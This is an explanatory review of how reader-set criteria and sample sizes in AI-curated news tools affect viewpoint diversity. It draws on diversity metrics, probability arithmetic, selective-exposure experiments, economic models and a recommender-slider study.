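# User-Set Criteria and Sample Sizes in AI-Curated News: Do They Widen Exposure or Entrench Existing Views?

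## What readers can set, and how diversity is measured

AI-curated news is news that software selects, orders, summarises or rewrites for an individual reader. The software may be a recommender system (a program that ranks articles by how well they are likely to suit the reader), a news aggregator, a social media feed or a conversational assistant. Many of these tools let readers set *selection criteria*, the rules for what the tool picks, for example by asking for more about taxes and less about sport, blocking a newspaper, or moving a slider towards the political centre. Readers may also be able to set the *sample size*, the number of items they ask the tool to draw or show, such as five stories instead of fifty.

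People disagree about whether readers will use such settings to look beyond familiar sources or to choose news that agrees with their existing beliefs. Psychologists and communication researchers call the second habit *selective exposure*. There is also a case for giving readers control whatever they do with it. In *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016) point out that choosing one's own news can strengthen a reader's autonomy, since in traditional mass media an editor decides what appears and in what form.

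### The settings

Readers can usually set some combination of topic, outlet, slant, style and number of items. *Slant* is the position of an article or outlet on a left-right scale. Style covers length, difficulty, tone and how much opinion the text contains. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) separates the selection of articles from their presentation, such as the headline and pictures, and from the generation of new text, in which a language model rewrites a story for one reader. Topic and outlet settings affect selection, and style settings affect presentation or the text. A slant setting can affect selection, as when the tool looks for a conservative article about a tax bill. It can also affect the text, as when the tool rewrites a neutral article from a conservative perspective, so that two readers who open the same story can read different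 versions.

Choosing outlets gives readers less control over slant than they might expect. Capozza and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly all the hard news that the 100 most-visited US outlets published online in 2019. Differences between outlets accounted for roughly 33% of the variance in slant, and the rest came from differences among articles within the same outlet. A reader who picks three centrist newspapers can therefore still get articles that vary considerably in slant.

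Ivan Dylko, a communication researcher at the University at Buffalo, distinguished settings by topic from settings by ideology in *How Technology Encourages Political Selective Exposure*. Asking for news about immigration is a topic setting, and asking for conservative news about immigration is an ideological one. In practice the two can overlap. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues give the example of an opponent of immigration who pays close attention to stories about the problems it causes and avoids stories about its economic gains. A request for "news about crime by immigrants" mentions only a topic, but it would select stories in much the same way. The experimental news recommender that Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* separates the two more cleanly. It had two sliders for each of eleven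 political topics, one for how much of the topic to show and one for its political stance, so a reader could move towards the centre on abortion and to the right on taxes.

All these cases are *user-set personalisation*, in which the reader chooses openly through sliders, lists or written instructions. In *system-set personalisation*, the tool infers what to show from the reader's behaviour. Other writers call the two self-selected and pre-selected, explicit and implicit, or, in Dylko's terms, user-driven and system-driven. The difference matters partly because a setting records a *stated preference*, what a person says they want to see, whereas a system-set feed learns mostly from clicks and votes.

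Most real tools mix the two. The recommender that Liu and colleagues built scored each article with the formula

s = 0.4 × r + 0.6 × (T + P) / 2

where r is the probability that the reader would vote the article up, which the program learned from the reader's earlier votes; T is the match between the article's topic and the reader's interests; and P is the match between the article's stance and the reader's. The interests and stances came from a questionnaire at the start, and the sliders could change them. So the part the reader could set directly had a weight of 0.6 and the part the system inferred had 0.4. A reader who moved every slider to the centre would still feel the pull of earlier votes. There is also a looser kind of mixture, which Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe: somebody who knows that Facebook's algorithm arranges the feed, and uses Facebook for that reason, has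 chosen system-set personalisation.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, described a personalised newspaper called "The Daily Me" in his 1995 book *Being Digital*. He supposed that a reader might pay the Boston Globe more for ten pages than for a hundred, if the ten were the right ones. He imagined a knob for turning personalisation up or down, and a slider that moved "both literally and politically from left to right". He also expected readers to want the opposite at times, such as a Sunday paper full of surprises, which he named "The Daily Us". Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw a danger in readers having this much control over their own news. In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), he asked readers to imagine a system in which everyone could limit themselves to conservatives, liberals or any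 other camp with a click. He argued that a democracy needs people to encounter material they would not have chosen in advance and to have some experiences in common.

Eli Pariser, a political activist and internet entrepreneur, blamed the algorithms instead. He coined the term *filter bubble* for the narrowed information diet that personalisation produces. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from his 2011 book, he gave three reasons why the bubble differs from picking a partisan channel: each person is alone in it, it is invisible, and nobody chooses to enter it. Someone who turns on Fox News can guess how its editors lean, but someone reading a personalised page may take it for an unbiased view of the world. In *The Filter Bubble*, a New York Times article of May 2011, Pariser asked companies to let people "shape and adjust our own filters". He was proposing the kind of control that Sunstein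 had feared, and their two positions still frame the argument over user settings. Neither position had much evidence behind it at first. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues reviewed the research in 2016 and found no strong reason to worry about filter bubbles, though they added that personalisation on news sites was still in its infancy and that this could change.

### From the pool to belief

Any effect a setting has on a reader's views passes through several steps. The tool shows some of the articles it can draw on, and the reader opens some of those, reads some of what they open, and comes to believe some of what they read. The selection can narrow at any step, and evidence about one step is weak evidence about the next.

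Capozza and colleagues describe research finding that publishers that block the programs AI companies use to collect web pages are disproportionately large, factually reliable and centrist or left of centre. This leaves assistants such as ChatGPT with a pool of sources that is less factually reliable and slants more to the right. A reader who asks such an assistant for "a balanced selection" gets one drawn from that pool.

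*Exposure* is what appears on the reader's screen, and *engagement* is what the reader then does with it, such as opening, reading, voting or sharing. Exposure is harder to record. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) asked participants to install a browser extension that saved copies of the search results on their screens. They then separated the links participants saw, the links they followed straight from the results page, and everything they visited on the web. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news* (2023), researchers with access to aggregated data on 208 million US Facebook users compared the political news that could have reached people's feeds with what they saw and what they engaged with. Both studies found that people engage with a more one-sided set of news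 than they see. These records don't show whether people read the news, since a click shows only that a page opened.

With user-set criteria, selective exposure can occur both when readers write the rule and when they pick from the articles it lets through. With system-set personalisation, the tool guesses the rule instead. The kind of rule also matters. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues distinguish selective exposure from *selective avoidance*. They report some evidence that people seek out *like-minded* content, which agrees with their political position, but much less that they avoid *opposing* content. The setting "more from the left" gives a liberal reader more like-minded content and still lets other articles through, whereas "only from the left" builds in avoidance by excluding all other articles, including ones the reader might have opened out of curiosity. Dylko made a similar point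 about print in the University at Buffalo's *UB researcher develops model to show effects of personalizing online information* (2015), saying that people in a town with two newspapers might still look at the rival paper because there was little else to read.

"Entrenching" someone can mean narrowing their news diet or making their beliefs firmer. Sunstein linked the two through *group polarisation*, the finding that people who discuss an issue with like-minded others tend to end up with a more extreme version of their starting view. He explained that such groups produce mostly arguments for their own side, and that members adjust their positions to win the others' approval. The first explanation applies fairly easily to someone reading a one-sided selection alone, but the second requires other people.

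What people see can change without a measurable change in their attitudes. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) reduced the amount of content from like-minded friends, pages and groups in some users' feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated users saw, against 53.7% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including ideological extremity and hostility between parties, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Participants did not choose the change, and it lasted only three months, so the experiment cannot settle how years of self-chosen news affect people. But it does mean that neither a wider news diet nor softer beliefs is good evidence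 of the other.

### Three measures of a selection

Three numbers describe the political make-up of a set of articles. All are calculated from a slant score for each article, usually on a scale in this literature from −2 (extreme liberal) through 0 (centre) to +2 (extreme conservative). For n articles with slants s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, Liu and colleagues define the measures as follows.

*Average slant* is the sum of the scores divided by the number of articles:

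average slant = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

*Extremeness* is the average distance from the centre, so that −2 and +2 both count as 2:

extremeness = (|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |sₙ|) / n

*Viewpoint diversity* is how evenly the articles are spread over the five positions. Write p₋₂ for the share of articles at −2, p₋₁ for the share at −1, and so on. Then

viewpoint diversity = −(p₋₂ log p₋₂ + p₋₁ log p₋₁ + p₀ log p₀ + p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂) / log 5

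The top line is *entropy*, a quantity from information theory that measures how hard it would be to guess the position of an article picked at random from the set. Entropy is 0 if every article is at the same position (an empty position adds nothing to the sum) and reaches its maximum, log 5, if the articles divide equally among the five positions. Dividing by log 5 normalises the result to between 0 and 1.

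Ten articles are enough to see how the measures differ.

| Ten articles | Average slant | Extremeness | Viewpoint diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two at each of the five positions | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Five at −2, five at +2 | 0 | 2 | 0.43 |
| Five at −1, five at +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Ten at +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five at +1, five at +2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.43 |

For the evenly spread selection, the average distance from the centre is (4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4) / 10 = 1.2. For the selection split between the two ends, each share is one half, so the entropy is log 2 and the normalised entropy is log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

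The first three selections all have an average slant of 0, although one contains only centrist articles, one covers the whole range, and one contains only the two extremes. A reader who looked only at the average would call all three balanced. As the centrist selection shows, a moderate selection is not necessarily diverse. The most diverse selection possible on this scale has an extremeness of 1.2, so a reader who starts there and asks for less extreme news will get a less diverse selection. Extremeness also doesn't distinguish one-sided selections from two-sided ones, since ten articles at +1 have the same extremeness as five at −1 and five at +1.

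Viewpoint diversity is also an incomplete measure, as the last row shows. Its entropy score depends on how many positions a selection covers and how evenly, but not on where those positions lie. Five mildly conservative and five strongly conservative articles score 0.43, the same as five from each end of the scale. A selection can therefore become more diverse on this measure without containing a single opposing article, so the score has to be read alongside the average slant.

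The results also depend on which articles a researcher counts. Liu and colleagues computed their measures on the 200 top-ranked articles for each participant, because a short list could not cover all 55 combinations of eleven topics and five positions. Each participant voted on only 30 articles, one at a time. The measures therefore describe what the tool was ready to show, a set smaller than the full pool but larger than what participants saw.

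Studies also take their slant scores from different sources. Liu and colleagues used ratings from AllSides, a website that rates news for political lean. Robertson and colleagues scored whole news sites by who shared their links on Twitter, and they warn that a score of 0 means Democrats and Republicans shared a site's links equally, not that the site is neutral. Nyhan and colleagues scored Facebook pages by the predicted politics of their audience. A score for a whole outlet misses the variation between its articles, which accounted for two thirds of the variance in the US data above.

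News also varies in more than political position. In a manifesto on news recommenders, Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) list other dimensions, including topics, perspectives, actors, language and style. They argue that there is no gold-standard measure of diversity, and that maximising an arbitrary one without thought can fragment the news supply. Ten articles about immigration, two at each of the five political positions, would score a perfect 1 for viewpoint diversity but would not cover taxes, health care or foreign policy.

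## What criteria and sample size do to a selection: arithmetic and models

Selection criteria and sample size affect a selection in different ways. The criteria determine what share of the eligible articles opposes the reader's politics, and the sample size determines how many chances the reader has of meeting one. Call the share q and the number of items n. If the tool draws at random from a large pool, each item has a probability of 1 − q of not being an opposing one. The probability that all n items miss is (1 − q)ⁿ, so

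chance of at least one opposing item = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 40% of the pool opposes the reader's politics and the reader sets no criteria, a selection of five items has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of including at least one opposing article. Suppose the reader then adds a criterion, such as "prefer conservative sources", that makes the tool one-tenth as likely to pick any given opposing article as any other article. In a pool of 100, the 40 opposing articles now count as 4 against the 60 others, so q, the chance that a given pick is an opposing article, falls to 4/64, or 6.25%. The chance of getting at least one is 28% with five items and 72% with twenty. If a criterion excludes opposing articles entirely, the chance is zero, however many items the reader requests.

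| Effect of the criterion on opposing items | Their share, q | Average number in 5 items | At least one in 5 | At least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 2 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Half as likely | 25% | 1.25 | 76% | 99.7% |
| Ten times less likely | 6.25% | 0.31 | 28% | 72% |
| Excluded | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A larger sample can therefore make up for a mild criterion and partly make up for a strong one, but it can't make up for an exclusion. With the strong criterion, the reader would need 36 items for a 90% chance of seeing at least one opposing article, compared with five items with no criterion. One opposing article is also little exposure. Under the strong criterion, a selection of twenty items contains 1.25 opposing articles on average, or one in sixteen. In a random draw, a larger n makes an opposing article more likely to appear but doesn't change the average share of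 opposing articles.

The formula's result is slightly too low when the pool is small. If there are only ten articles about a local election, four of them opposing, and the tool draws five without repeats, it misses all four only if all five come from the other six. That happens in 6 of the 252 possible draws, so the chance of at least one opposing article is about 98% instead of 92%. A reader who asks for all ten gets all of them, unless a criterion excludes some.

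Sample size also affects the viewpoint diversity score without any change in criteria. In a small draw some positions are missing by chance, which lowers the entropy. Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, derive an approximation for this effect. If N items come from a pool spread evenly over K categories, the average normalised entropy is about

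1 − (K − 1) / (2N ln K)

The formula was applied to topics, but the mathematics is the same for the five positions from extreme liberal to extreme conservative. With twenty articles, it gives an average score of 0.94, and an exact calculation gives 0.93. With five articles, the approximation is rougher, giving 0.75 when the exact average is 0.70. So a reader who asks for five items will usually score lower than one who asks for twenty, even if both draw from the same balanced pool with the same settings. A researcher comparing them has to score the same number of items for each.

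### Ranked lists

Most news tools score every eligible article, sort by score and show the top n, rather than drawing at random. Suppose the score depends only on political match and the pool holds 60 like-minded and 40 opposing articles. The first 60 places then all go to like-minded articles, so a reader who asks for 50 items sees no opposing articles. A random draw of 50 from the same pool would contain about 20 opposing articles.

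Real scores combine several factors, which lets some opposing articles through. Liu and colleagues' formula weights the predicted vote at 0.4 and the topic match and stance match at 0.3 each. Suppose the predicted vote is 0.5 and each match ranges from 0 to 1. An opposing article on the reader's favourite topic scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.5, the same as a like-minded article on a topic that doesn't interest the reader (0.2 + 0 + 0.3). A like-minded article on the favourite topic scores 0.8, so it ranks above both. The opposing article appears only if the list is long enough to extend beyond the best matches, so the share of opposing articles usually rises with n in a ranked list, unlike in a random draw.

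That advantage depends on how far down the list readers get. If a reader moves on from each item to the next 80% of the time, they reach the twelfth item in about 9% of sittings (0.8¹¹). For this reader, a list of twenty with its first opposing article in twelfth place differs little from a list of five. A conversational assistant can draw on twenty articles and print one paragraph about them, so what the reader sees depends on how the assistant weighs the articles in its summary.

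### Asking again

A reader who dislikes a selection can refresh the page or repeat the request to an assistant. Small samples make it easy to get an agreeable selection this way, because their make-up varies more by chance.

If a pool is split evenly between agreeable and opposing articles, five items drawn at random are at least 80% agreeable (four or five out of five) in 6 of 32 equally likely outcomes, or 18.75% of the time. Twenty items are at least 80% agreeable (sixteen or more) about 0.6% of the time. With three tries, the chance of getting at least one such selection is 1 − 0.8125³, or about 46%, for five items and about 1.8% for twenty. A reader who kept trying until one appeared would need about five tries on average with five items and about 170 with twenty.

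Small samples are as likely to lean against the reader as toward them, so the bias comes from the rule for when to stop drawing. Suppose a reader keeps the first five-item selection that is at least 80% agreeable, or the third selection if none of the first three qualifies. The selection they keep is 61% agreeable on average, compared with 50.4% for twenty-item selections. Half of all the articles the tool drew are still agreeable on average, counting the rejected selections. A log of the reader's screen would therefore show balanced exposure, even though the articles they kept to read would lean their way.

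### Stopping when the evidence pleases

That reader is imaginary, but psychologists have watched real people stop searching sooner when they like the answer. Peter Ditto and David Lopez published the classic experiments in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* carries a summary by the psychologist Dan Gilbert. Ditto and Lopez told participants they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who hoped for green waited much longer before accepting the result than people who feared it.

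In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards one at a time, and most of what they read was unflattering. Those who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something good, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few.

People may check bad news more carefully because it is unlikely, as well as because they wish it were false. Serious illnesses are rare, so a patient who wants a second opinion on a bad diagnosis may be responding to the odds. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, designed an experiment in which the pleasant and unpleasant answers were equally likely. They analysed 84 participants, who each played 80 rounds of a game. In every round, televisions and telephones moved past on a conveyor belt until the participant judged whether the factory was a television factory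 or a telephone factory. A television factory made 60% televisions and 40% telephones, and a telephone factory the reverse.

The researchers also told each participant that they had "invested" in one kind of factory. Participants won points when they were in that kind and lost points when they were in the other, whatever they answered. They earned separate points for correct answers, so they had a reason to want one answer to be true but no reason to favour it in their judgements.

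Participants still judged 53.7% of factories to be the desirable kind, significantly more than the share of desirable factories they had visited. They watched fewer items before judging a factory desirable than before judging it undesirable. They mistook 31% of the undesirable factories for desirable ones, but only 25% of the desirable ones for undesirable. A second experiment with 92 participants gave the same pattern.

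Gesiarz and colleagues then fitted a *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence pushes a marker towards one of two thresholds and the person answers when it reaches one. They found that the marker started slightly closer to the pleasant answer (0.512, where 0.5 is neutral) and moved faster when the participant was in the desirable factory. The second bias appeared in the estimates for 87% of participants. More evidence can correct a biased starting point, but if people give pleasant evidence extra weight, each further item adds some of the same distortion. Taking longer still helped, since slow answers were more accurate than fast ones.

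These effects are modest. Participants in the factory game could not choose where their evidence came from, and they had no political identity at stake. The game also captures only part of what a news app reader can do, because a reader can stop early and also change the criteria or ask for a new selection.

### How many items to offer

Other psychologists have varied the number of items directly. In the usual experiment, a participant makes a preliminary decision, such as whether a company should invest in a particular country. The participant then sees a list of short summaries, half supporting the decision and half conflicting with it, and marks the ones they want to read in full.

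Fischer, Jonas and colleagues (2005), in *Selective exposure to information*, limited how many pieces of information participants could ask for. The limit increased their preference for supporting information. Hinting that information was scarce had the same effect without an actual limit. Two further experiments found that the effect arises because people expect supporting information to be of higher quality, and a limit makes them more careful to pick the best.

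Changing the number of items *on offer* gave a different result. Fischer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *Selective exposure and information quantity*, found that people who saw ten items preferred those that agreed with their decision, whereas people who saw only two strongly preferred the one that disagreed. Their explanation was that people choosing between two items mainly notice that one agrees and the other doesn't, while people with more to choose from look for the best items and expect those to be the ones that agree.

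The two results are compatible, because one concerns how many items a person may choose and the other concerns how many they choose from. On a news app, an assistant that returns two articles might encourage a reader to open the opposing one, provided it returns one from each side. A busy reader who opens three articles from a list of twenty is in the conditions that favoured like-minded articles in both sets of experiments. So a larger sample size can show readers a wider range of views while leading them to open a narrower one, which could not be predicted from the probability formula alone.

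Whether items appear together or one at a time also affects which ones people choose. Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2001), in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, argued that people outside the laboratory rarely see all the available information at once. They find one item, read it and then decide about the next. In their first experiment, 36 students at the University of Munich decided whether health insurance should cover alternative medicine. The researchers then offered them sixteen one-page expert statements, either as a complete list or one after another. Students in the sequential condition showed a stronger preference for statements that supported their decision. After later experiments, the researchers attributed this to the sequential presentation, which led people to keep returning to their decision and become more committed to it, and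 not to reading items between choices. A feed that shows one story per screen resembles the sequential condition more than a page of headlines does. However, Fischer, Lea and colleagues (2011), in *The process of selective exposure*, set out to explain why confirmatory search weakens over time, so a strong preference early in a session need not last.

None of these experiments randomised how many items a news reader may request. The researchers fixed the number or the order, and the participants were gathering information about a decision, which differs somewhat from reading the news. The effect of the sample-size setting on real news reading is therefore inferred from a related task. Readers who choose short lists may also differ from those who choose long ones, for instance in having less time or less interest in politics.

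### Why readers might choose like-minded sources

Much of the laboratory work treats a preference for information that agrees with one's views as a flaw in reasoning. Some economists have shown that this preference can be reasonable, or at least that it doesn't require faulty logic, and their models lead to different predictions about how readers will use selection criteria.

The economist Wing Suen, in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (2004), assumed that readers want to make the right decision and that sources simplify what they know into a recommendation. An example shows why a reader might then prefer a like-minded source. A reader who is 70% sure that a tax cut would help the economy must decide whether to support it, and has time to read only one newspaper. If the tax cut would help, a friendly newspaper always says so and a hostile one says so half the time. If it wouldn't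 help, the hostile newspaper always says so and the friendly one says so half the time.

With no paper, the reader supports the tax cut and is right 70% of the time. With the friendly paper, they follow its advice and are right 70% + 15% = 85% of the time, because criticism from a friendly source must be true. The hostile paper doesn't make them right more often. If it attacks the tax cut, the reader still thinks there is a 35/65, or 54%, chance that the tax cut helps, and so supports it anyway. If it praises the tax cut, the reader supports it, as they would have without the paper.

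Choosing the friendly paper also affects the reader's confidence in the tax cut. The paper praises the tax cut 85% of the time, and each time the reader's confidence rises from 70% to 82%. If the tax cut fails, the reader has an even chance of having become more confident in a mistake. Reading the hostile paper as well would bring the reader's confidence back to 70% whenever the two papers disagree, but it would not change any of the reader's decisions.

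The result depends on the reader knowing how each paper leans, which is easier with familiar outlets, as field experiments on outlet choice have found. The friendly paper must also sometimes publish unwelcome news. A selection by outlet can still include that news, but a criterion based on each article's slant, such as "only articles in favour of the tax cut", filters out the one report that could have changed the reader's mind. The reader is then right 70% of the time, the same as if they had read nothing.

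Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer started from a less flattering assumption in *The Market for News* (2005). Their readers dislike slanted stories in general but also enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Let d be the position that the facts support, b the reader's belief, χ the strength of the reader's dislike of slant, and φ the strength of their taste for confirmation. The amount of slant that suits the reader best is then

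slant = φ / (χ + φ) × (b − d)

Suppose the facts support −1 on the left-right scale and the reader's belief is at +1. If the reader's tastes for accuracy and confirmation are equally strong, the ideal slant is ½ × 2 = 1, which puts the ideal story at 0. If the taste for confirmation is three times as strong, the ideal story is at +0.5. Mullainathan and Shleifer found that competition between newspapers does not remove this slant. When readers hold different beliefs, two newspapers divide the market and move apart, although someone who reads both can get a more accurate picture than a single newspaper would give. A newspaper has to choose one slant for all its readers, but a language model that rewrites each story can give every reader the slant they like best. The economic model therefore predicts that people with a strong taste for confirmation will use slant settings to get it.

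*Media Bias and Reputation* (Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2006) assumes that readers have no taste for confirmation. They want the truth but cannot tell which sources are good, so they judge a source partly by whether its reports sound plausible. Suppose the same reader, who is 70% sure that the tax cut helps, reads a newspaper that is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). If it reports that the tax cut helps, the reader's estimate that the newspaper is excellent rises from 50% to 56%. If it reports the opposite, the estimate falls to 39%. This gives newspapers that care about their reputation a reason to lean towards what readers already believe. In the model, this incentive weakens when readers can later find out what was true, and when there are more independent sources.

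The reputation model fits Fischer and colleagues' finding that people expect information supporting their views to be of higher quality. It also suggests that a criterion with no political content can produce a political selection. A reader who asks an app for "reliable sources only" and picks those sources personally may, in good faith, choose mostly like-minded ones. Showing that reader how often each outlet's past reports were right could widen the list, but would do little for readers who want confirmation for its own sake.

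### Simulated recommenders

Computer scientists have also simulated what happens when users give a recommender instructions. An early example is Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *User-controllable Recommendation Against Filter Bubbles*, which dates from before conversational assistants were in wide use. Their design warns people when their recommendations have become narrow and accepts commands such as "more items in this category" or "no bubble" for a category. To obey a command, the program adds a bonus to each item's score:

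new score = old score + β × r

Here β is the strength of the control. When a user asks for more of a category, r is 2 for items in that category and 1 for all others. When a user asks to escape their usual category, r is 0 for items in it and 1 for all others. The program also reduces the influence of the user's past behaviour, which would otherwise keep favouring the kinds of items they used to choose.

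No users gave any commands in the experiment. Wang and colleagues took existing records of films and books that people had rated, found people whose favourite category later changed, and assumed that those people would have asked for a change. For the "less of my usual category" command, the program also guessed which categories the user might want next. For the "more of this category" command, the researchers told it the right answer. These are the results with one of the two recommender programs they tested:

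| Ten-item lists | Share from the old favourite category | Share from the new favourite category | Categories per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, no command | 54% | 23% | 3.0 |
| Books, "less of my usual category" | 2% | 63% | 2.1 |
| Books, "more of this category" | 0.2% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Films, no command | 60% | 22% | 8.7 |
| Films, "less of my usual category" | 25% | 33% | 9.1 |
| Films, "more of this category" | 35% | 100% | 8.1 |

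Asking for less of the usual category sharply reduced its share in both datasets. But the book lists ended up with fewer categories than before, because the program replaced the old favourite with the category it predicted would be the next one. A simpler version, which lowered the old favourite's scores without predicting a replacement, removed the old category just as thoroughly and kept three categories per list. Asking for more of a named category filled the entire list with it. The film lists still covered about eight categories, but only because most films belong to several.

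The commands did improve accuracy. For books, the ten-item list included 3.3% of the titles a person went on to rate highly when the program knew the right category, up from 1.2% with no command. A list can therefore match a person's later ratings better and still be less diverse. The experiments did not cover news or political slant, and readers who ask for opposing articles may not keep wanting them. Still, the results suggest that asking a news tool to "show me the other side" can produce a selection as one-sided as the old one.

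Wang and Chang studied the balance between an algorithm and the people a user follows. In their model of a social media feed, a message comes from the algorithm with probability ρ and from the user's network otherwise. If u is the mixture of topics the algorithm thinks the user likes, and n is the mixture that the network supplies, the feed is

h = ρu + (1 − ρ)n

Each user then shares some of what they see. Those shares reach the user's followers and update the algorithm's estimate of what the user likes. The simulation used the topics of 549,675 tweets by members of the US Congress, divided into 21 categories, and a simulated network of 18,076 users. Wang and Chang measured the diversity of the topics that users shared.

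Diversity was 0.57 with no algorithm, peaked at 0.61 when the algorithm supplied about 12% of the feed, returned to its starting level at about 35%, and fell to 0.36 when the algorithm supplied the whole feed. A small algorithmic share can raise diversity by adding what the user's network lacks, as a feed with two topics shows. Suppose the network supplies 30% tax news and 70% health news, while the algorithm supplies 90% tax news. If ρ is the algorithm's share of the feed, the share of tax news is 0.3 + 0.6ρ. The feed is evenly split when ρ is one third. When ρ is two thirds, the feed has 70% tax news and is as unbalanced as the network alone. Above two thirds, it is more unbalanced than the network alone.

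In this model, the personalisation knob that Negroponte imagined would give the widest range of topics at a low setting above zero. But the model has the platform, not the reader, set ρ, and it deals only with topics. It also leaves out people's tendency to follow others with similar interests, which Wang and Chang say would probably move the peak. They fitted the model to Twitter data from 2014 to 2018 and estimated that ρ had reached about 0.50 by 2018. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, the year of a presidential election, so they could not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the campaign.

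The simulation also varied the number of messages a user sees in each round, its closest equivalent to a sample-size setting. In a smaller version with five topics and no algorithm, average diversity rose from about 0.62 with one message per round to 0.93 with five, but only to 0.97 with ten. With the 21 topics from Congress, the gains levelled off at about six messages. The gains were smaller when the algorithm supplied more of the feed, because extra messages mostly repeated topics the user already preferred. When the algorithm supplied more than 96% of the feed, more sharing made the mix of topics less diverse.

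## Laboratory experiments in which readers set their political preferences

Programmers decide what simulated users want, so simulations can't show how people would use a political setting. Three groups of researchers have run experiments in which participants either set the political mix of their news or rated collections with different political mixes. The oldest experiment dates from 2010, and the newest took place in 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared.

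### A recommender with sliders

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments between September and December 2021 and published it in May 2024. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Participants had to live in the United States, have voted in 2020, and answer at least two of three political questions correctly, such as which of four outlets is the most conservative. Of the 850 people who took the screening survey, 595 passed and 146 took part. The researchers excluded 44 who had ignored instructions hidden in test articles, which left 51 participants with sliders and 51 without.

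The pool held 40,000 articles from 41 US outlets, with 8,000 at each of the five positions from extreme liberal to extreme conservative. Real news supplies are rarely this balanced. Because this one was, any narrowing in the experiment came from the program or the participants.

Each participant first agreed or disagreed with eleven statements, such as "Gun laws should be stricter than they are today", and rated their interest in each topic. The program used the answers to build a starting profile. If someone's answers put them at −2 on abortion, the researchers trained the program on 25 abortion articles at −2, labelled as liked, and 25 at +2, labelled as disliked. The researchers therefore built selective exposure into every profile before the participant had read or rejected any articles.

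Participants then read articles one at a time and voted each one up or down, or skipped it, until they had cast 30 votes. This took about an hour. The control group could influence the selection only by voting, while the other group could also use the sliders.

In the scoring formula, a vote changes only the prediction of what the reader will like, which has a weight of 0.4. A slider indirectly changes the topic match or the stance match, each weighted 0.3. The stance slider for a topic shows the average slant of the top-ranked articles on that topic. When a participant drags it from −1.5 to 0, the program tries different values for the reader's stance, re-ranks the articles each time, and stops when the top-ranked articles have roughly the requested average.

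The slider sets only an average, so participants could not specify whether they wanted centrist articles or a mixture from both ends of the political spectrum. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could not ask, for example, for both liberal and conservative articles about taxes.

The researchers also made sure that participants saw the sliders. Every article had a link to them at the top, and the program opened the slider page after every five articles and after three down-votes in a row. The instructions told participants that they could move the stance slider "to receive more articles in your preferred stance". This wording, which contains no reference to variety, suggests using the slider to match the selection to one's politics. The experiment therefore tests how people use a control when they are repeatedly shown it and given a hint about its purpose.

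### Results by starting point

For each measure, the researchers ranked all 102 participants by their starting value and split them into thirds, so a participant could be in the high third for extremeness and the low third for viewpoint diversity. The table gives the change between the start and end of the session.

| Starting value | Extremeness, with sliders | Extremeness, without | Viewpoint diversity, with sliders | Viewpoint diversity, without |
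|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Low | +0.15 | −0.12 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Medium | −0.43 | about −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| High | −0.40 | about −0.01 | −0.37 | −0.24 |

A fall of 0.43 in extremeness equals moving 86 of the 200 top-ranked articles one step towards the centre. Among people who started with a fairly partisan selection, those with sliders made it milder, while those who could only vote hardly changed it. People who started with a mild selection made it slightly more partisan with the sliders. Liu and colleagues suggest that readers may be looking for a "sweet spot" of extremeness and move towards it from either side.

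Viewpoint diversity fell in both the slider group and the control group. Four equally filled positions score 0.86 and three score 0.68, so a loss of 0.17 is roughly the loss of one position out of four. Among participants who started with the most diverse selections, the slider group lost 0.37 and the control group lost 0.24. A loss of 0.37 is larger than the drop from five equally filled positions to three. In the middle third, the sliders seem to have preserved some variety. The researchers suspect that votes made the control group's selections more uniform, while the sliders let people keep some range.

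Average slant moved towards the centre too. The thirds, which the researchers call strong liberal, liberal and conservative, began at averages of −1.9, −1.0 and +0.9. Among readers with sliders, the strong liberal third moved 0.44 to the right and the liberal third moved 0.62. The conservative third moved towards the centre in both groups, by 0.43 among those without sliders.

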